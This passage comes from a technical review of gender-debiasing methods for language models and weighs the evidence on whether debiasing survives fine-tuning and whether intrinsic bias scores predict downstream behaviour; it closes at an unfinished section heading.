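Gendered words should therefore keep their meaning while the embedding of "nurse" changes. The user can apply the first loss to the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and either to the stereotypical word alone or to every word in its sentence. Applying it only to the stereotypical word, in all layers, worked best overall.

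The first loss can penalize a word that is already gender-neutral. Suppose "she" is (−0.6, 0.8), "he" is (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0, 1). "Nurse" is equally close to both pronouns and has no component along the gender direction, but its loss is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The second coordinate might represent being a person, which nurses have in common with anyone called "he" or "she". Training with this loss pushes the model to remove that shared information too.

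Kaneko and Bollegala tested five models on three SEAT tests and five language tasks. As a control, they pooled the gendered and stereotypical words and assigned each word's role at random.

| Model | Significant SEAT results, before → after | Task average, before → after | Task average, random roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 → 2 | 75.8 → 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 3 → 1 | 80.6 → 68.7 | 66.5 |
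| ALBERT | 2 → 0 | 79.2 → 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 2 → 1 | 70.9 → 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 1 → 0 | 72.0 → 73.6 | 72.6 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about twelve points each. They lost even more with random roles, so the damage seems to come from the extra training itself, as Kaneko and Bollegala suspected. ELECTRA's apparent gain comes entirely from one very small task, and its scores on the other four fell. DistilBERT's improvement on SEAT is also doubtful, because two of its scores changed sign and ended at −0.83 and −0.66. The significance test detects only bias in the expected direction, so it misses such reversals.

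The random control also did surprisingly well on an inference test. "The doctor bought a car" neither implies nor contradicts "The man bought a car", so an unbiased model should call such pairs neutral. Context-Debias raised BERT's average probability for "neutral" from 82.3% to 87.8%, but the control with random roles raised it to 85.8%. So more than half of the improvement didn't depend on which words the method treated as stereotypical.

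### Swapping genders in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training text instead of the vectors. For a sentence such as "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", it adds a copy with "she" and then trains the model further on both, so that "doctor" appears equally often with each pronoun. But automatic swapping also turns "she gets pregnant" into "he gets pregnant", so it weakens accurate gender associations as well as stereotypes.

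Dropout debiasing needs no word lists. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal values during training, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Raising the dropout rate during further training may weaken the association between "nurse" and "she", though it may also weaken useful ones.

Augmentation can almost eliminate a bias when the training text closely matches the test. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) trained BERT for 200 passes through about 6,500 news sentences, each with a pronoun and one of 60 occupations. Their bias score is the average absolute log-ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". It fell from 1.27 to 0.08, so the more likely pronoun went from about 2.4 times as likely as the other to about 1.06 times. Accuracy on film reviews stayed at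 about 92%. But the test used the same 60 occupations, so it doesn't show whether the effect extends to other jobs. The procedure also didn't work for RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split some occupation words into pieces.

### Comparing the methods

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared these methods, except Context-Debias, along with iterative nullspace projection and Self-Debias, which uses a prompt to identify biased continuations and makes them less likely. These are the gender results for BERT. The ideal score is 0 on SEAT and 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Higher is better in the last two columns.

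| Method | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language modelling | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 | 77.74 |
| Augmentation | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 83.08 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 83.04 | 76.28 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 80.63 | 76.76 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 84.20 | 77.81 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 84.09 | – |

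Augmentation and dropout raised BERT's bias score on SEAT and hardly changed the other two bias scores. Augmentation improved the CrowS-Pairs result by three sentence pairs out of 262. Nullspace projection did best on all three bias tests but damaged language modelling the most. Sent-Debias had smaller effects on bias and did almost no damage. Self-Debias doesn't change the model's vectors, so SEAT and the understanding tasks can't measure its effects.

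The damage was much greater in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word. Sent-Debias gave it the best StereoSet score, lowering the score from 62.65 to 56.05. But its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose from 30.2 to 65.5. StereoSet's combined score would not reflect most of this damage. With the figures from Meade and colleagues, its formula gives about 68 before debiasing and 77 after, which looks like a clear improvement.

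Meade and colleagues warned that a model can approach the ideal score of 50 by getting worse at modelling language. They judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it improved bias scores most consistently across gender, race and religion, with little damage to language modelling. GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT even before debiasing, which they took as a reason to doubt the test.

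The last column of the table shows the average score on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging grammar, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Debiasing lowered BERT's average by at most 1.46 points, and three of the four methods slightly raised GPT-2's. Meade and colleagues thought that debiasing left these skills largely intact, perhaps because fine-tuning on each task let the models relearn what they had lost.

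### Why the averages understate the damage

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, objected that most GLUE items have little to do with gender. A model could get much worse at understanding sentences about women or nurses with little change in its average score. By their count, about 24% of the items in the nine GLUE tasks contain a female word, and 11% contain an occupation.

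They debiased BERT with three methods during fine-tuning and measured the change in performance separately for items with female, male and occupational words. Averaging their results over the nine tasks gives these changes in points:

| Method | All items | Female words | Male words | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
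| Context-Debias | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

With dropout and with Context-Debias, performance fell about twice as much on items with female words as it did overall. The largest difference on any substantial task was in grammar, where augmentation lowered scores by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 points on items with female words. In some tasks, the overall score and the score on items with female words moved in opposite directions. Context-Debias raised film-review accuracy by 0.22 points overall but lowered it by 0.15 points on reviews with female words.

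Kaneko and colleagues also varied the share of training sentences in which they swapped gendered words. As the share rose, performance on items with gendered or occupational words fell further behind the original model's. Overall performance only fluctuated on two of the three tasks they plotted.

The size of the effect is uncertain. By the same count, 98% of the items in one question-answering task and 79% of the film reviews contain a male word, which is implausibly high. The search may have counted "he" inside "the", which would make the male group nearly the same as the full set of items. It could also have inflated the female group by counting "her" inside "other". These errors would dilute the differences, so the true damage could be larger than the table shows. However, the average losses are below two points, and some of the groups are tiny, with only 27 items containing female words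 in the smallest task. The study also can't separate the loss of facts about pregnancy from the loss of stereotypes that happened to help.

### UGID: the same computation for "he" and "she"

BERT and GPT-2 are small by current standards, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer methods act inside models with billions of parameters. *UGID* (Ding, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 14 billion parameters so that replacing "he" with "she" hardly changes their internal computation.

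They describe the model as a graph. The nodes are the vectors for each word in each layer, and the edges are attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector draws on the others. For two prompts *x* and *x′* that differ only in gender, the node loss is in essence

$$L_{\text{node}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\omega_{l,t}\,\big\|H_{l,t}(x)-H_{l,t}(x')\big\|^2$$

$H_{l,t}$ is the vector for word *t* in layer *l*, and $\omega_{l,t}$ gives more weight to words that the pronoun attends to. The edge loss similarly compares the attention each word receives in the two prompts. Ding and colleagues added the node loss because constraining attention alone worked in GPT-2 but largely failed in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A third loss acts on the output:

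$$L_{\text{logit}}=\big(\log P(\text{he}\mid x)-\log P(\text{she}\mid x')\big)^2$$

Further terms in UGID's training loss keep the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. To preserve legitimate gender information, UGID also trains on anchor pairs such as "king" and "queen" and penalises any change from the original predictions for them. The training set has only ten occupation pairs and six anchor pairs.

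Ding and colleagues measured bias as a ratio, where 1 is ideal. After debiasing, Llama 3's average ratio fell from 7.14 to 0.94 on prompts like those used in training and from 9.00 to 1.06 on unfamiliar ones. The model still passed every test of definitional gender, and its perplexity on the anchor sentences barely changed. Ordinary augmentation brought the average ratio to 1.16 on both sets of prompts, and that model also passed the definitional tests, but its perplexity changed drastically.

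Most of UGID's effect on this score seems to come from the simple output loss. Without any of the three debiasing losses, the ratio on familiar prompts was 4.56. Restoring only the output loss brought it to 1.03. Leaving out just the edge loss gave 1.00, which is closer to the ideal than the full method's 0.94. The graph losses make the internal vectors for "he" and "she" prompts far more alike, but this is expected because they train the model to do so.

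This similarity could be a drawback when a text says that a particular doctor is a woman. The model needs to retain that fact, but the node loss pushes it to treat the two versions alike. The anchor pairs protect the gender information in "queen" but not facts about a particular person.

Results also varied between models and kinds of bias. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, UGID left an average ratio of 1.15 on familiar prompts, slightly worse than augmentation's 1.12. For unfamiliar prompts, the same row gives an average of 2.14 and a maximum of 1.42, which can't both be right because an average can't exceed the maximum. When Ding and colleagues applied UGID to regional stereotypes in Llama 3, it reduced one ratio from 433 to 0.97, but accuracy on the definitional anchors fell from 100% to 50%.

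### Overriding biased neurons

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, propose a debiasing method that requires no training. They look for the neurons (individual numbers inside the model) that contribute most to bias, and replace them with a constant whenever the model runs. They tested it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Mistral with 7 billion.

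The first step is to find words that trigger stereotypes in the model. The program gives the model sentences to complete, such as "The gender of this sensitive person is ___", and calculates the entropy of its answers, which measures how evenly they are spread. A 50–50 split between male and female has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90–10 split has 0.47. The five adjectives with the lowest entropy for Llama 3.1 were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

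Forward attribution then scores each neuron $h_j$ in the vector that the model's last layer converts into word probabilities:

$$\text{score}(h_j)=\bar h_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,[1/H]}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{h_j=\alpha\bar h_j}d\alpha$$

Here $\bar h_j$ is the neuron's normal value, and α scales it up from zero. If the other neurons stay fixed, the integral equals 1/*H* at the normal value minus 1/*H* at zero. A high score therefore means the neuron makes the model more certain of a person's gender. Backward attribution instead puts the gender in the prompt and scores neurons by how much they make the model's choice of words such as "gentle" differ between men and women.

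| Test | Llama 3.1, original | Forward | Backward | Llama 3.2, original | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet gender score (ideal 50) | 77.3 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 82.4 | 69.6 | 67.5 |
| WinoBias pronoun gap (ideal 0) | 25.3 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 91.4 | 18.7 | 3.0 |

In this variant of the WinoBias test, the model fills a blank with "he" or "she", and the score compares stereotypical with anti-stereotypical choices. Backward attribution almost eliminated the difference between the two. On StereoSet, both forward and backward attribution left a substantial preference for stereotypes, although language modelling scores fell by less than two points. The StereoSet percentages are consistent with a test of 128 items, so forward attribution changed the result by about 11 items in Llama 3.1. Overriding randomly chosen neurons reduced bias less, which is evidence that attribution finds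 relevant neurons.

Lin and colleagues also used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. Ambiguous questions don't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown", while clear ones state the answer. Averaged over gender, nationality and religion, backward attribution raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 74.5% and lowered it on the clear ones from 91.2% to 89.0%. For gender alone, accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose only from 69.1% to 70.7%. Nationality accounted for most of the average gain.

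A theorem in the paper shows how bias reduction depends on changes to the output. If *B* measures bias and *y* is the output of the last layer, then for some point *y\** on the line between the old and new outputs,

$$|\Delta B|\le\|\nabla B(y^*)\|\,\|\Delta y\|$$

A small change in output can therefore greatly reduce bias only where bias is very sensitive to output. The theorem doesn't imply that the change is harmful, but the override applies to every prompt, and the method has no anchor pairs to protect words such as "queen".

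### The cost in current models

Other recent work suggests that how much ability a model loses depends heavily on the type of intervention. *BiasGym* (2025) found that switching off attention heads lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by about 3% on average, while steering, which shifts the model's internal vectors as it runs, caused no drop. In *BiasFreeBench* (2025), a method that edits a trained model's weights reduced bias more than further training on preferred answers did, but it also weakened general abilities. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reported significant losses in language modelling for most existing methods, and changes of only 0.2 to 1.42 points for its own method.

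Such losses may occur partly because, as *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) argues, neurons linked to bias often also support other language and reasoning functions. Its method instead strengthens neurons that represent knowledge about bias, and it preserved general abilities better than the methods it was compared with.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that methods aimed at one kind of bias often changed others, sometimes for the worse. The methods could also damage language modelling, occasionally catastrophically, though larger models withstood this better.

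Kaneko and colleagues' objection about GLUE also applies to MMLU and other broad tests. Few exam questions depend on whether a patient is a man or a woman, so a debiased model could get worse at those questions and still keep its overall score.

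## Does a debiased model stay debiased after fine-tuning?

Developers usually fine-tune BERT or RoBERTa on data for their own task, which changes the same weights that debiasing changed. If the benefits of debiasing survived fine-tuning, one laboratory could publish a debiased model and everyone who built on it would benefit. Otherwise, each developer would have to reduce the bias again, often without the gender labels that many methods need.

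Steed and colleagues call it the "bias transfer hypothesis" that stereotypes learnt in pre-training carry over into the fine-tuned system and do harm there. If the hypothesis is wrong, debiasing a pre-trained model may still make that model less offensive, but it won't make a recruiter's classifier fine-tuned from it fairer. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 seem to have incompatible results. One found that debiasing carries over to new tasks, another that changes to the pre-trained model hardly affect bias after fine-tuning, and the third that debiased models relearn their biases.

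### Debiasing in one round of training, testing after the next

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset using a debiasing method. They then removed the classifier on top and fine-tuned the rest of the model on new data without debiasing.

They compared the result with plain fine-tuning, which skips the first round of training, and with ordinary transfer, which includes that round but leaves out the debiasing. The second comparison matters because an extra round of training can change a bias score by itself.

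Most of their experiments weren't about gender. Hate speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences that name a group, such as "I am a Muslim", and toxicity classifiers often flag harmless posts in African American English. To make a hate speech classifier rely less on group names, Jin and colleagues added a penalty to its training:

$$\min_f\;\ell_c+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap\mathcal W}\|\phi(w,x)\|^2$$

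Here $\ell_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal W$ is a list of 25 group names, and $\phi(w,x)$ is how much the model's prediction changes when the word *w* is deleted from the text *x*. This penalty didn't work for gender, so in that case they used adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to make a gender classifier fail.

The table shows their main results, with lower scores being better throughout. The hate speech score adds up how far each group name's false positive rate is from the overall rate. The occupation score is the average true positive rate gap on *Bias in Bios*, and the pronoun score is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences.

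| First round → second round | Plain fine-tuning | Ordinary transfer | Debiased transfer | Debiasing on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech: Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Hate speech: half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Occupations: half → other half | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Occupations → pronouns | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

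Ordinary transfer accounts for about three quarters of the fall from 20.0 to 12.2. Debiasing added the remaining 1.8 points, which is less than the variation between training runs of the debiased models (a standard deviation of 3.3). The evidence for debiasing is stronger when both rounds use halves of the same dataset, where it accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

Debiased transfer across datasets gave its clearest gain on dialect. After plain fine-tuning, a toxicity classifier correctly labeled as non-toxic 78.8% of a large set of presumably harmless tweets in African American English. Ordinary transfer made almost no difference (79.0%), while debiased transfer raised the figure to 81.2%. Debiasing on the final task slightly lowered the figure. Oddly, debiased transfer didn't help when the two rounds of training each used half of the same dialect dataset.

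The results for gender are much weaker. Only one experiment tested whether debiasing for gender alone carries over to a different task, in which the model learnt to classify occupations and then to resolve pronouns. Debiasing undid about half of the harm done by the occupation training, but skipping that training would have worked better. In a later experiment, a model debiased on three datasets at once reached a gap of 4.9, but only one of its six training runs produced a usable model. A more stable variant reached 8.7.

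Debiasing on the final task worked best by a wide margin in the four rows where Jin and colleagues also tested it. They acknowledged this and presented their approach as a less demanding option for people who lack the labels or expertise to debias on the final task.

### Why might debiasing survive at all?

Jin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradient of φ, which measures how sensitive the model's reliance on a group name is to changes in its parameters θ. For a small change in the parameters,

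$$|\Delta\phi|\approx|\nabla_\theta\phi\cdot\Delta\theta|\le\|\nabla_\theta\phi\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

If the gradient is small, the first steps of fine-tuning can't change the reliance much.

At the minimum of the combined loss, the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss exactly cancel. Both can be large, and they are small only if the first round ended well. Fine-tuning without debiasing removes the penalty and leaves the classification gradient unopposed. If that gradient is large, the model moves straight back towards relying on group names, whereas if it is small, little pushes the model to change.

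In Jin and colleagues' hate speech models, both the reliance on group names and its gradient stayed low throughout the second round. The explanation is plausible, but they checked it only with the penalty on group names, the method that failed for gender.

Jin and colleagues tried to protect the debiasing by freezing the debiased encoder and training only a new classifier on top. This lowered bias in one of three tests and raised it in the other two. In the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, the hate speech score fell from 12.2 to 7.8, but from Gab to Stormfront it rose from 6.9 to 8.2. Freezing also reduced performance a lot, with Stormfront's main score dropping from 56.4 to 47.3. Jin and colleagues suggested that a frozen encoder is less flexible, which pushes the system towards simple but misleading cues. Letting the encoder change but penalising large changes made little difference.

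### Drastic changes upstream, the same gaps downstream

Steed and colleagues changed RoBERTa in several ways, some drastic, and tested whether the changes affected the system after fine-tuning. One version had random weights and no pre-training. In others, they added random noise to the embedding matrix. They also applied Sent-Debias, which subtracts gender directions from embeddings, at various strengths.

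Their upstream measure tests which pronoun the model associates with each of the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios*. For a template such as "she is a nurse", it compares the probability *p* of the sentence with a baseline π in which the occupation is hidden:

$$\text{PRB}_y=\log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}}-\log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

The downstream measure is the true positive rate for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies. Steed and colleagues calculated how strongly each altered model's biases across occupations correlated with those of the unaltered model.

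| Change | Correlation upstream | Correlation downstream |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Sent-Debias at 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Removing pre-training eliminated the upstream pattern and lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 80.4%, but after fine-tuning the same occupations showed much the same gaps. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gaps in occupation classification come mainly from stereotypes learnt in pre-training.

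The correlation of 0.96 for Sent-Debias shows that the pattern of gaps across occupations stayed nearly the same, but not whether the gaps shrank. If debiasing had halved every gap, the correlation would still be close to 1. The sizes of the gaps also barely changed at any debiasing strength. The classifier still recognised surgeons described as "he" 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she".

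"Fifty times" also needs care. Steed and colleagues added a multiplier γ to the subtraction:

$$\hat h=h-\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

Setting γ to 1 reduces the component along each gender direction $v_j$ to zero. Setting γ to 50 multiplies it by −49, which reverses and magnifies the gender information without deleting any of it. Fine-tuning could in principle learn to divide by −49 and restore the original. The ordinary strength, γ = 1, is therefore a fairer test of debiasing, and the downstream gaps stayed roughly constant there too.

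Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, argued that pronoun ranking, the upstream measure, suits Sent-Debias badly because the method leaves the model's inner layers alone and in effect neutralises the pronouns instead of the occupations. A low score is then weak evidence about stereotypes. But when they reversed the test to measure how strongly a pronoun predicts an occupation, Sent-Debias still did best of the methods they tried, so the objection doesn't overturn the result.

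### The task data as the source of the gap

If the gaps don't come from pre-training, the obvious suspect is the collection of biographies. Steed and colleagues tested this with a regression across models *m*, occupations *y* and templates *s*:

$$\log\text{TPB}_{m,y}=\beta_0+\beta_1\text{PRB}_{m,y,s}+\beta_2\pi_y+f_s+c_m$$

TPB is the ratio of true positive rates, and $\pi_y$ now stands for the share of "she" biographies in the occupation. The terms $f_s$ and $c_m$ account for differences between templates and between models.

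In unaltered RoBERTa, upstream and downstream bias correlate at 0.43, but this no longer supports the bias transfer hypothesis once the regression includes the share of "she" biographies. Adding that share raises the variation explained from 3% to 50% and changes the coefficient on upstream bias from slightly positive to slightly negative. Both the pre-training text and the biographies reflect the same society, in which most nurses are women, so the two biases resemble each other without one causing the other.

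Across the pre-trained versions, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio. A reduction of 0.3 in the upstream score, about what Sent-Debias achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The comparison between these associations is convincing, but the claim that the data explain most of the downstream bias is less so, because the regression that pooled all these versions accounted for under 9% of the variation.

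A regression also can't show that the share of women in an occupation causes the gap, so Steed and colleagues changed the share by discarding or duplicating biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she". The gaps hardly changed, and their pattern correlated at 0.94 with the original. An imbalance in numbers therefore can't be the whole cause. Steed and colleagues pointed out that resampling doesn't change the sentences in the biographies. If female surgeons' biographies tend to be worded differently from male surgeons', a balanced sample still contains that difference.

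Tokpo and colleagues' results support this reading. They debiased the large version of BERT with three methods, then fine-tuned it on the seven most male and seven most female occupations in *Bias in Bios*. They also tried changing the biographies, either by deleting gendered words and names or by adding a copy of each biography with the genders swapped. These are the true positive rate gaps:

| Biographies | No upstream debiasing | Context-Debias | Augmented pre-training | Sent-Debias |
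|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Gendered words deleted | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.121 |

None of the upstream methods made a real difference. Changing the biographies helped a little more. That improvement is no larger than the spread between Tokpo and colleagues' ten test splits (0.02 to 0.03), although they described it as significant.

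Swapping the gendered words in a test biography changed the classifier's output by 0.051 for ordinary BERT and only 0.007 with Sent-Debias. So a classifier can be almost unaffected by whether a biography contains "he" or "she" and still recognise women less often than men in some jobs. Most of that gap must come from other differences in the text.

Sent-Debias did well here because, as Tokpo and colleagues noted, in classification it removes gender from the sentence vector instead of from the vectors of individual words. This is more like filtering the classifier's input than debiasing the pre-trained model, so the result is weak evidence that a debiased model stays debiased after fine-tuning.

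Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the Steed design with BERT. Altering the pre-trained model again had little effect, and balancing the pronouns again failed. They then searched the biographies for common words whose BERT embeddings lie close to "he" or "she", checked by hand that these words were related to gender, and deleted the top 75. This reduced the gap in every occupation. Tokpo and colleagues had deleted gendered words and names with much less effect, so the choice of words seems to matter, though the two studies used different versions of BERT and different sets of occupations. Deleting these words also removes legitimate gender information, as does applying hard debiasing to every word.

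### An exception for words the task data rarely mention

Steed and colleagues' second task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, with 50 terms for groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim". The pre-trained model mattered more here than in the first task. Removing pre-training or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases remained. In the regression, a one-standard-deviation rise in the model's negative associations with a group went with a 3.7% higher false positive rate.

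The study best known for doubting bias transfer also contains a clear example of it. In a model with no pre-training, deleting every comment that mentioned the groups from the fine-tuning data left a pattern of bias unrelated to the original (a correlation of 0.09). In pre-trained RoBERTa, the pattern stayed almost intact (0.93). After the deletion, RoBERTa labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The fine-tuning data no longer contained that word, so the association must have come from pre-training.

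### Do debiased models relearn their biases?

*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko and colleagues, 2022) covers more models and methods than either of the other two studies. The researchers debiased each of seven models (four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT) with Context-Debias, counterfactual augmentation and dropout. They then fine-tuned the models for three tasks: classifying occupations, judging whether one sentence implies another, and rating how similar two sentences are. In the similarity test, an unbiased model should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking".

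All three methods reduced bias on the intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning, bias was generally lower on the similarity task but higher on the other two tasks. Applying Context-Debias to the basic version of BERT improved every intrinsic score but worsened every extrinsic one.

Kaneko and colleagues blamed the training data, which they said can carry bias in two ways. Instance-related bias is in the text itself, as when a sentence expresses a prejudice or pairs a job with one gender. Label-related bias comes from the answer attached to a text. The pair "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" is harmless, but labeling the first sentence as implying the second teaches the model that nurses are women.

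The distinction between instance-related and label-related bias is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. To measure instance-related bias, the researchers compared how often feminine and masculine words occur in each dataset. Masculine words were about 1.6 times as common in the similarity data, 1.7 times in the biographies and 2.5 times in the inference data. The number of models that became more biased followed the same order, but three datasets would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The similarity dataset was also much the smallest, with 5,700 examples against 251,000 and 392,700, so training on it had less opportunity to change a model. Counting masculine words also doesn't show whether "he" appears with "doctor" more than with "nurse". The researchers didn't measure label-related bias.

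The researchers tested two of the models, one BERT and one RoBERTa, every 500 steps of fine-tuning up to step 5,500. Extrinsic bias rose on all three tasks, which they took as proof that the models were relearning what debiasing had removed.

However, the bias scores of the original, undebiased models rose too. Part of any such rise may come from learning the task, because a classifier that can't yet recognise surgeons has no gap between male and female surgeons, and the gap can open only as it improves. To show relearning, a debiased model would have to start out less biased than the original and then lose that advantage. In some cases the debiased model scored as more biased than the original from the early stages. These results are good evidence that debiasing failed to help the final system, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning undid the debiasing.

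Kaneko and colleagues also misdescribed the study they were disputing. They wrote that Jin and colleagues had tested only one model and two datasets, both about gender stereotypes. Jin and colleagues did test one model, but they used six datasets covering three kinds of bias, and only two of the datasets concerned gender. They claimed only that the debiasing effect is partly preserved after fine-tuning, and they warned that this was not guaranteed.

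### Can an intrinsic score predict a system's behaviour?

Developers often choose a model by its intrinsic bias score, which makes sense only if the score predicts how a finished system will behave. Kaneko and colleagues compared intrinsic scores with the bias scores of finished systems across 28 models, seven originals and their 21 debiased versions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

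| Intrinsic measure | Occupations | Sentence similarity | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | −0.02 → 0.24 | 0.53 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.17 → −0.17 | −0.08 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.05 |
| AULA | −0.20 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.13 | 0.30 → 0.17 |

In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for models without fine-tuning and the figure after it is for fine-tuned models. AULA is a later sentence-pair measure that shows the model the whole sentence instead of masking words. After fine-tuning, only the correlation of 0.38 between StereoSet and sentence similarity was statistically significant. It means the two measures agreed on which of two models was more biased 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On occupations, the most relevant task for hiring, the highest agreement was 62%.

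The occupation score may be part of the reason. Kaneko and colleagues averaged the gap over all 28 occupations, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel out and hide a real relationship.

The problem also affects static embeddings, which predate BERT. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared WEAT scores for static embeddings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained systems across several tasks and languages. They found a positive correlation only in very restricted settings, and often found no correlation or a negative one. They advised researchers to keep using WEAT to study bias in human texts but to stop relying on it to judge models.

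Later work traced some of the disagreement to mismatched tests. There is no particular reason to expect a WEAT score based on names and careers to predict how a system treats "physician" and "secretary". *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the extrinsic tests themselves. The correlation with WinoBias rose to moderate to high, but the correlation with hate speech detection stayed close to zero. A perfect WEAT score of 0 still corresponded to a WinoBias gap of about 10 points, so using WEAT as a substitute would underestimate the bias.

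*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same sensitivity in contextual models. An intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with extrinsic ones explained only 2.5% of the variation when it was computed on WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data. An intrinsic score can thus be informative when it uses the text and words of the intended task, but it then loses its main advantage, which is that it's supposed to work before anyone knows the task.

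*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model's intrinsic bias score can change while its downstream behaviour stays the same. It also notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

### Image models that keep their biases

Research on images points the other way, towards biases that survive fine-tuning. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a simple linear classifier. In logistic regression, each training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the weights *w* in proportion to

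$$\nabla\ell_w(x_i,y_i)=\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where σ turns a score into a probability. The bracket is a single number, so every update is a multiple of some training example. Fine-tuning can't alter the weights in a direction that none of the examples contain.

Suppose a surgeon classifier has weights (2, −1), where the first coordinate measures surgical vocabulary and the second measures feminine words. If every biography used for fine-tuning has a 0 in the second coordinate, every weight update also has a 0 there. The second weight therefore stays at −1, and the classifier will still give a woman's biography a lower surgeon score if it contains feminine words.

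If debiasing had already changed the −1 to 0, the same fine-tuning would leave it at 0. But if the biographies contain feminine words that help to predict the labels, enough training will move the weight to a value determined by the data, whether it started at −1 or 0.

Salman and colleagues tested the idea in neural networks by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on these pictures and then fine-tuned it on other image collections that contained no squares. The fine-tuned network still made more mistakes when a square was added to a new picture. The effect was stronger when they fine-tuned only the last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole network. With whole-network fine-tuning, the effect was weaker in most other network designs. Adding squares to random fine-tuning pictures removed the effect,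 but only when they fine-tuned the whole network.

They also tested a gender bias, using photographs of celebrities. The first dataset contained 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so the network learnt to associate men with old age. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women. It still tended to judge men as old, whether they fine-tuned only the last layer or the whole network. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the bias persisted even with a balanced set of men and women.

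The bias in this experiment was deliberately strong, and the network had to judge age both before and during fine-tuning. A language model's general association between "nurse" and "she" is less closely related to the task of sorting biographies. But ordinary biases also survived fine-tuning. Networks trained on unaltered ImageNet associate a yellow circle with tennis balls, and yellow circles still skewed their answers after fine-tuning for a task with no tennis balls.

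### Why the studies seem to disagree

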